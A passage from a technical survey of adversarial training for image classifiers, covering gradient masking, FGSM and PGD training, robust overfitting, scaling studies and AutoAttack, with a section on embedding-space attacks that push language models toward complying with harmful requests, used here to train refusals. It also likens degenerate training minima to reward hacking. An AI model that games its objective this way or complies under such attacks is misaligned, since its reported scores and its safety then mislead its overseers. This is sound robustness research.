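Tramèr and colleagues found a better explanation in the training objective. Single-step training minimises a(θ), the loss at the perturbation that the attack finds, and they point out that a sufficiently flexible network can bring this close to zero in two very different ways:

$$a(\theta) \approx \varphi(\theta) \approx 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad a(\theta) \approx 0 \ll \varphi(\theta)$$

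As before, φ(θ) is the highest loss in the box. In the first case, the network is robust. In the second, harmful perturbations exist but the single-step attack no longer finds them. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designers didn't intend.

A loss with one input shows how little has to change for the attack to fail. Take

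$$L(\delta) = 1 + 0.9\,\delta - 2\,\delta\, e^{-50\delta^2}, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1$$

Without the last term, the loss would be a straight line that rises to the right. The last term never changes the loss by more than about 0.12 and has practically vanished at δ = ±0.5, but it changes the slope at the clean input, δ = 0, from 0.9 to −1.1. FGSM therefore steps left to δ = −1, and the loss logged during training would be 0.1, although the worst case is a loss of 1.9 at δ = 1.

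In ordinary overfitting, a network learns to withstand one kind of strong perturbation but remains weak against others. In the degenerate case, the perturbations themselves become weak, so they should also do less harm to other networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested this prediction on the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. One-step examples computed on it caused an error rate of 31.1% on an ordinary Inception v4 network, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3.

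They also compared the one-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that the iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. The paper's conclusion only makes sense if these figures are shares, although its wording, that the attack gets "within" 19% of the optimum, would literally mean the reverse. The true shares may be smaller, because the iterative attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

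Adversarial training also reduced the average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations from 0.13 to 0.02, leaving their directions almost unrelated. But 0.13 was already low, and 19% is a small share of the worst loss, so one-step attacks were poor inner maximisers on ImageNet even before training on them made them worse.

Qin and colleagues measured the same weakness on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues found it when they trained the same networks with FGSM and with PGD. Later researchers saw robustness disappear suddenly partway through a training run.

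### Gradient masking

The degenerate minimum is one form of gradient masking, a term that *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot explain the idea with a classifier that outputs only a label, such as "airplane", and no probabilities. A tiny change to the image then leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the image. But removing the probabilities doesn't correct any of the classifier's errors, and an attacker can still exploit them with a transfer attack from a smooth substitute model.

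A gradient can also be useless without being zero. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) counts it as gradient masking when gradients are too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this. In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot believed that adversarial training mainly flattened the model and so removed its gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found otherwise for the adversarially trained ImageNet network. Its average gradient norm was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the problem was the gradient's direction, as in the wrinkled curve.

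Transfer attacks give the simplest evidence of masking. The table shows how often two versions of Inception v3 misclassified images under attacks that step towards the least likely label, with a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Error after ordinary training | Error after one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
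| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The white-box one-step attack raised the adversarially trained network's error rate about 5 points above its clean rate, while the transferred attack raised it about 14. On the ordinary network, the white-box attack did far more harm than the transferred one, as is normal. It was therefore wrong to assume that adversarial training would protect at least as well against attackers without access to the model. Training did reduce the harm from transferred examples, but by much less than the white-box results suggested.

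*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had reported a similar reversal on MNIST. After FGSM training with a budget of 0.15, white-box FGSM with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 10.1% of images, while transferred examples succeeded on 38.5%. After training with a budget of 0.3, the two rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. The paper concludes that training against larger perturbations avoids masking. Tramèr and colleagues also trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 but found masking in most of their networks, so their results don't support this conclusion. One network had an error rate of 3.7% under white-box FGSM and 29.3% on examples transferred from a network with a different architecture.

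Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including transfer attacks succeeding more often than white-box ones and a larger budget not making an attack more successful. Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network shows the second sign. Its accuracy under the one-step attack stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% for every budget from 2/255 to 16/255. But the ordinary network's accuracy barely depended on the budget either, so this sign is weak evidence when the attack takes only one step.

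A third sign of masking is that single-step attacks beat iterative ones, but this did not happen here once the iterative attack took enough steps. Such masking protects a network from the attack used in training but from few others. Athalye and colleagues distinguish this learned masking from defences whose design breaks the gradient, for example by adding operations with no derivative. They found gradients broken by design in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference. Masking remains one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later fails, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024).

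### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is confined to the neighbourhood of the clean image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, does this in two moves:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Each component of z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the first move raises or lowers every pixel by α at random. With α = ε/2, half the budget goes to the random move and half to the gradient step. The attack still computes only one gradient, and the two moves together can't exceed the budget.

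On the wrinkled curve, the random move leads to δ = 0.5 or δ = −0.5. The slope is about 0.9 at both points, so the gradient step goes right in either case. From δ = 0.5 it reaches the worst point, with a loss of 1.9, and from δ = −0.5 it returns to the clean input, with a loss of 1. Plain FGSM ends at a loss of 0.1. Two gradient steps of 0.5 from the clean input end at a loss of 1, because the first goes left and the second returns to the clean input.

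The random step had a similar effect on the ImageNet network, an adversarially trained Inception v3. It raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's gradients at clean images were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, but by much less, which suggests that they too have some misleading curvature near the data.

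On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found a partial remedy for masking in the same comparison, which was to randomly drop some of the input pixels during training. After FGSM training, one architecture that did this had an error of 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% with the random step, so it showed no sign of masking. Without the random dropping, the same architecture had errors of 4.3% and 40.6%. They think that random dropping helps by making the training perturbations more varied. But they found little benefit in other architectures, and earlier research had found that dropping pixels seriously reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

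A better single-step attack doesn't necessarily make a better training method. The random step in R+FGSM exposed masking in networks trained on plain FGSM, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples, it reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM and only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can weaken its training attack only because the attack uses that network's own gradients. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other networks with fixed parameters. The network in training cannot influence those perturbations, so it can lower its loss on the perturbed examples only by classifying them correctly.

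For each batch, the program chooses at random between the current network and one of the fixed ones, computes one-step perturbations on the chosen network, and replaces half of the images with the perturbed versions. Because the fixed networks don't change, the program can compute their gradients once for the whole training set. A batch therefore takes less computation on average than in ordinary single-step training, although the networks being trained needed more passes through the data.

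Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 in this way and tested it with attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in training. The last column shows the highest error rate under any of 20 such attacks, which included iterative FGSM and PGD:

| Training of Inception v3 | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transferred error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
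| One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Taking perturbations from two fixed networks cut the worst error on transferred attacks by almost 7 points but raised the error on clean images by 1.6 points. Adding a third fixed network barely improved robustness to transferred attacks and made the white-box result much worse, because fewer of the training perturbations came from the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues infer that separating the attack from the network being trained matters more than the variety of perturbations.

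The method also reduced masking. The one-step attack reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss with two fixed networks and 18% with three, and the latter is close to the 19% for an ordinary network. Two gradient steps again did more harm than a random step followed by one gradient step.

Under stronger white-box attacks, however, the ensemble-trained networks and those with plain one-step training had similarly high error rates. Tramèr and colleagues found this with both the iterated least-likely attack and the random-step attack. Repairing the gradients had made the one-step attack informative again, but a better search could still find harmful perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against transfer attacks, so Athalye and colleagues left the method out of their study of white-box defences.

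Even the narrower claim depends on the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error under a future transfer attack, but it is useful only if that attack isn't much stronger than the ones used in training. In a competition at the NIPS 2017 conference, their Inception ResNet v2 model came first of 70 defences in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. They then published the model, so later attackers could compute gradients on it. In the final round, the defence with the best worst-case result randomly altered images before feeding them to this published model, and the most harmful attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 53.6%.

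Transfer attacks also improved. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) computed perturbations on four ordinary ImageNet networks together and fooled eight leading defences 82% of the time on average, without using any information about them.

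## Training experiments with PGD, from small networks to large ones

Single-step training left networks vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues also gained no robustness on ImageNet by training on iterative examples. Mądry and colleagues trained robust networks on smaller images, using PGD from a random start for the inner maximisation. They took 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

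The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but 6.4% under FGSM. PGD training raised its accuracy under FGSM to 95.6% and lowered its accuracy on clean digits to 98.8%. In the hardest test, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts, the PGD-trained network classified 89.3% correctly.

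CIFAR-10 was much harder. The best network kept only 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Both networks did at least as well at budgets smaller than those used in training, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

### Ordinary, FGSM and PGD training compared

In the same experiments, Mądry and colleagues compared inner maximisers by training two residual networks, one ten times as wide as the other, separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In the third column of results, the attack makes a small random move before the FGSM step.

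| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | Random move, then FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is the sign of label leaking. Under PGD they misclassified every test image, slightly worse than networks with no adversarial training. The random move did not reveal the masking here, as it had in Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet network. A defender who tested the wide network only with single-step attacks would have measured 95% robust accuracy.

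An attacker could defeat the wide FGSM-trained network without access to it. PGD examples computed on an independently trained copy also reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, while examples from an ordinary network reduced it to 56.5%. The two FGSM-trained networks evidently had much the same weaknesses. The wide PGD-trained network kept 64.2% accuracy against examples from its own copy.

FGSM training failed in this way only at large perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough within the box for FGSM to produce perturbations close to PGD's, which makes FGSM a reasonable inner maximiser.

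### What small networks cannot learn

Mądry and colleagues also varied the size of the MNIST network. They started with 2 and 4 filters in the convolutional layers and 64 units in the next layer, then repeatedly doubled these numbers. Small networks learned to read digits when trained on clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they gave the same answer for every image.

When a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, giving the same answer for every image is a sensible solution to the min-max problem, because its loss under attack is lower than that of an accurate but fragile classifier. A classifier that always gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. An accurate but fragile classifier may give the correct digit a probability of only 0.01 under attack, for a loss of 4.6.

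Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why network size matters. A straight line may separate two sets of points and still cut through the boxes around those points. Keeping every box on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network may not be able to represent. In their experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell as the networks got larger.

On CIFAR-10, however, widening the PGD-trained network tenfold raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points (see table).

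Thresholding pixels also helps on MNIST in a way that it doesn't on photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β), so it outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the output stays at zero when an attacker raises a black pixel by 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so thresholds remove much of the perturbation with little loss of accuracy. But the filters aren't enough on their own. When the researchers built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

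### Robust overfitting

Part of the low CIFAR-10 score came from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first reduction, test accuracy under 10-step PGD rose to 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on perturbed training images continued to fall.

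In ordinary training of large networks, longer runs rarely do such harm, and researchers usually train for as long as they can afford. Rice and colleagues found this decline, which they named robust overfitting, on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
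| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, training started from published models, and the final accuracy varied widely from one pass to the next. When the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the decline was smaller on the three datasets of small images and even larger on ImageNet.

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which keeps the parameters from the best point in the run. Choosing that point on the test set would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. A ResNet-18 selected this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

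Rice and colleagues also concluded that stopping plain PGD training early can match almost all the gains claimed for newer algorithms up to that time. Those comparisons had set the best checkpoint of a new method against the last checkpoint of the old one. TRADES, a modified training loss from 2019, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under 20-step PGD, which many researchers regarded as a large improvement over plain PGD training. But it came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested with the same attack, reached 57.7%.

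Results under AutoAttack support these findings. On RobustBench, the early-stopped PGD model has a robust accuracy of 53.4%, the TRADES model 53.1% and the entry for Mądry and colleagues 44.0%. The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the other two, so early stopping doesn't account for the whole difference.

Rice and colleagues tried other remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18. Penalties on the size of the weights left final robust accuracy at 47.0% or less. Masking out part of each image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. None of these matched early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline in robust accuracy more gradual but lowered its peak. Wider networks had higher peak and final robust accuracy, but it still fell after the peak.

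Only more data brought a clear improvement. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from outside the dataset, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and robust accuracy reached 59.8% at the best checkpoint. It averaged only 52.9% at the end of training because it fluctuated strongly from one pass over the data to the next.

Another remedy is to average the parameters over the course of training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) lists results for PGD training of a ResNet-18 with and without averaging. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5% with averaging and 44.3% without, although each model was the checkpoint that did best on held-out images. Clean accuracy was 3 points lower with averaging, and training time was almost the same.

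Robust overfitting differs from the failure of FGSM training because the attack keeps finding effective adversarial examples during training. At the end of a PGD run, the network still resists PGD on nearly half of the test images, but its robustness has become specific to the images it trained on. Rice and colleagues saw the same decline in test robustness with TRADES and with single-step attacks from a random start, so it doesn't depend on one inner maximiser. Robey and colleagues attribute the decline to the attack's use of cross-entropy, and their BETA attack reduced it. But additional training images also help, which suggests that a shortage of data is at least a large part of the cause.

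### More steps in the inner loop

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, training with more than four PGD steps hardly raised robust accuracy, though more steps might be expected to help if PGD falls short of the worst case. BETA gained more from additional steps, but its clean accuracy fell.

Common practice has changed little since 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a 10-step attack as the usual choice on CIFAR-10 and use steps of 2/255. Ten steps of that size can move a pixel from one edge of the box to the other, but seven cannot.

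By their estimate, a ten-step training iteration already takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one. Going from ten steps to twenty would nearly double that. The extra computation could instead go toward a larger network or a longer run, which is where the best results of recent years have come from.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% for the wide network and from 92.7% to 79.4% for the narrow one. The larger drop for the narrow network fits their explanation that a network needs more capacity to learn a robust decision boundary.

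A second explanation is that robust classification takes more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a simple problem in which the points in each class are normally distributed. A single labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier for this problem, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension.

This loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that images from different classes in common datasets usually lie more than 2ε apart. The boxes of radius ε around them then don't overlap, so some classifier could label every point in all of them correctly. But training on 50,000 images may not find that classifier, and some points in the box around a photograph may no longer look like the same object, even if photographs of other classes are far away.

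TRADES lets the researcher choose how to balance the two kinds of accuracy. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels. The loss for one image is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. This term penalises any change in the output that a permitted perturbation can cause, whether or not the original output was correct. A larger β gives more weight to stability.

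Suppose one network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, while another gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Plain PGD training uses only the loss on the perturbed image, which is 0.51 for both networks. With β = 5, the TRADES loss is 1.24 for the first network and only 0.46 for the second, which gives the correct label a lower probability on the clean image but changes its output less when the image is perturbed.

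The inner maximisation changes too. The divergence has its minimum value of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. Iterative FGSM starts at the clean image and would never move from it. PGD's random start, which is otherwise only useful, is therefore essential here.

A larger β doesn't always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with different values of β. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. The best value in this setting was 3.

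These clean accuracies are far above the 87.3% of 2017, and the main reason seems to be data. Wu and colleagues also trained the transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and computer-generated images. With CIFAR-10 alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of generated images, because the run on CIFAR-10 alone repeated the same images a thousand times without early stopping and must have overfitted. Even so, clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points, so improving one does not always require sacrificing the other.

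### More images, larger networks and longer runs

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures that resemble their training data. The history of the RobustBench ranking shows how much robust accuracy rose once researchers had more images. All the networks below are WideResNets, a family of residual networks whose names give the number of layers and the width relative to a standard network. The last column shows the lowest robust accuracy RobustBench has recorded for each model.

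| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | 34-20 | None | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Real photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

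The third and fourth rows are the most directly comparable because they come from the same paper and use the same type of network. Additional photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. Generated images improved small networks as much. A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million of them reaches 58.5% robust accuracy, slightly above the 58.1% of the best model of any size trained without additional images.

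*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang and colleagues, reports the 2023 result, which used fewer generated images than the 2021 entry but a better generator. Bartoldson and colleagues adopted most of Wang's method: ten PGD steps, the TRADES loss with β = 5, weight averaging, and label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. They then asked how best to divide a given amount of computation between network size and the number of images.

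To find out, they trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. E and B depend on the quality of the images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. The constants A, a and b come from the fit.

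According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the generated images are good. In one version of the fit, with a hundred times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. The formula also implies that the 2023 model had too many parameters and too few images. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computation. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the 2023 model, which has 267 million parameters.

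Their largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.7%. The resulting model was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. The second entry takes the finished network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. That model scores 75.3% against AutoAttack, the highest figure in Bunzel's collection, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowers its score to 73.1%.

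Wu and colleagues report a higher score for a model that is not in the ranking. Their larger transformer, also trained with ten-step TRADES, reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack. They report an improvement of 3.9 points over a 2023 model that had 71.1%, but their lead over Bartoldson and colleagues is 1.3 points.

The length of training mattered as much as the type of network. The smaller transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% after 6,000, while the larger one went from 72.2% after 2,000 to 75.0% after 10,000. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual in these experiments, the longest run processed 500 million images, the same number as the largest run of Bartoldson and colleagues. With 50 million generated images, Wu and colleagues no longer needed early stopping and used the last checkpoint each time.

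They had also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, so they checked whether this explained the gain. The new optimiser raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet only from 67.3% to 67.4%. The transformer needed the new optimiser, because it reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with the usual one.

Researchers have also trained much larger networks on larger images. In mid-2024 the best entries in the leaderboard's ImageNet ranking reached just under 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Wu and colleagues note that transformers lead that ranking. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) increased the size of the largest adversarially trained model from about 200 million parameters to 1 billion.

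The inner maximiser hardly changed while robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 ranking rose by almost 30 points. The strongest later models take ten sign steps instead of seven, usually on the TRADES loss. The number of attack steps was therefore not the main limit on the early PGD-trained networks.

### A ceiling below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues use the formula to predict that scaling alone will raise robust accuracy only to about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest run. An extrapolation that long can't be precise, but the estimate would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for such a run to be feasible.

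The team suspected that some perturbed images no longer showed the object in the label. Three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 AutoAttack images that their best model had misclassified. On average, they classified about 64% correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. If people could correctly classify every image that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

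Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 of the images as invalid, based on answers from the three people and the language model GPT-4. For 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong label. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. Excluding the invalid images would raise the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Three researchers from the same team are a very small sample, and the match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The images are stronger evidence, because they show that a budget of 8/255, which usually leaves a photograph recognisable, can change what some CIFAR-10 images depict. The min-max objective then trains the network to label a picture a horse when people no longer see one. A better inner maximiser would find more of these pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary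 evidence that attacks used in training produce them too.

### Do generated images flatter the scores?

Pan and Yao object to rankings in which the leading models train on hundreds of millions of generated images. They argue that so many generated images blur the boundary between the training and test distributions, which may make estimates of robustness too optimistic. They also point out that the leading entries differ in architecture, length of training and data, so a higher score doesn't show that a model's training algorithm is better.

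The second point is clearly right, as the table above illustrates. The first is plausible but harder to judge. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 produces images with the same framing, resolution and choice of objects as the test set, so a network can become very good at this one collection of small photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7%, more than the 2023 model trained on real ones too. This could mean that generated images are good training data for robustness or that they cover the test distribution unusually densely. Pan and Yao ban additional images from their benchmark, which makes its comparisons fairer but doesn't measure the bias. Testing the same models on newly collected photographs would be more informative.

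### From pixels to the embeddings of language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change it by a small amount such as 8/255, so PGD doesn't apply to the text itself. Searching for harmful replacements takes too many trials to repeat at every training step. However, the model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers.

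*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) uses this gradient for the inner maximisation. The attack shifts the embeddings of a harmful request by a limited amount to make the model more likely to comply, and the parameter update then makes compliance less likely. One version adds a loss on ordinary text to keep the model useful, much as the first term of TRADES protects clean accuracy. On models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the training also improved resistance to attacks that change the text itself.

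The min-max problem and the gradient steps carry over from images to token embeddings almost unchanged, but the guarantee does not. For images, the box contains exactly the inputs that the assumed attacker may submit, so a low worst-case loss rules out every permitted attack. A shifted embedding, however, usually corresponds to no token, and a user who completely rewrites a request may move its embeddings far outside the budget without changing its meaning. Robustness to embedding attacks can therefore help against textual ones, as it did in these experiments, but the min-max problem does not ensure that it will.

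The size of the budget is also harder to justify for embeddings. People can see how much a change of 8/255 per pixel alters an image, but a distance between embeddings depends on the scale the model learned. If training can change that scale, the model can weaken the attack by enlarging its embeddings. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers in 2014, their networks similarly enlarged the activations.

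## Tests of trained models with attacks they were not trained on

Attacks not used in training can show whether a network's score under PGD reflects real robustness. If a different attack with the same perturbation budget causes many more errors, PGD missed them, and a better inner maximiser could have found them during training. If the errors appear only under a larger budget or another kind of change, the attack is using perturbations outside the box that the min-max problem covers, so even a perfect maximiser would not have prevented them.

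### The defences that fell in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose inventors claimed they withstood white-box attacks. They attacked each defence using a dataset and budget its inventors had chosen. Seven of the defences broke their gradients, and the researchers developed a workaround for each way this happened.

Some defences apply an operation to the image that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a slight change leaves it at 0.5, so the gradient is zero. An attack can keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat it in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. If the classifier's gradient then points towards a brighter pixel, the attack raises the pixel in small steps until it passes 0.55 and the classifier receives 0.6.

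Other defences change the image or the network at random, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attack averages gradients over many random draws. Defences that run a long optimisation loop on the image make gradients vanish or explode. The attack avoids differentiating through this loop by expressing the image in terms of other variables.

These attacks cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%.

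The two defences with intact gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, kept only 15% at about half that budget. It computes iterative examples on one finished network, adds them to the training set of a second, and otherwise trains the second on single-step examples. Two networks are little evidence, but the result suggests that robustness depends on running a multi-step attack on the current model throughout training.

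Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Their attacks also took expert work on each defence, and most researchers who publish a new defence will not put that work into breaking it.

### How AutoAttack searches

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) set out to build a test that does not have to be tuned for each defence. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss.

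An attack with a fixed step size can stall near a peak, as it did on the earlier sine curve, where it kept alternating between 0.50 and 0.75. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on networks trained with PGD and with TRADES, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, and none of the step sizes reached as high a loss as APGD, their own version of PGD.

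APGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The attack therefore explores the box first and later refines its best result. On the sine curve, it would go back to 0.50 and close in on the peak at 0.52.

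Cross-entropy can also leave PGD with no direction to follow. Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, but they still need it to be nonzero. If a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient is rounded to zero. A network can reach this state without becoming more robust. Suppose its scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.14. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the cross-entropy becomes zero in single-precision arithmetic.

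Croce and Hein therefore use a margin that they divide by the spread of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With z for the scores, y for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

In the example, DLR is −0.5 both before the multiplication (−2/4) and after it (−200/400). It is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

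AutoAttack runs APGD once on cross-entropy, then once on a targeted form of DLR for each of nine wrong classes. Each CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong classes, so the attack targets all of them and the search resembles BETA.

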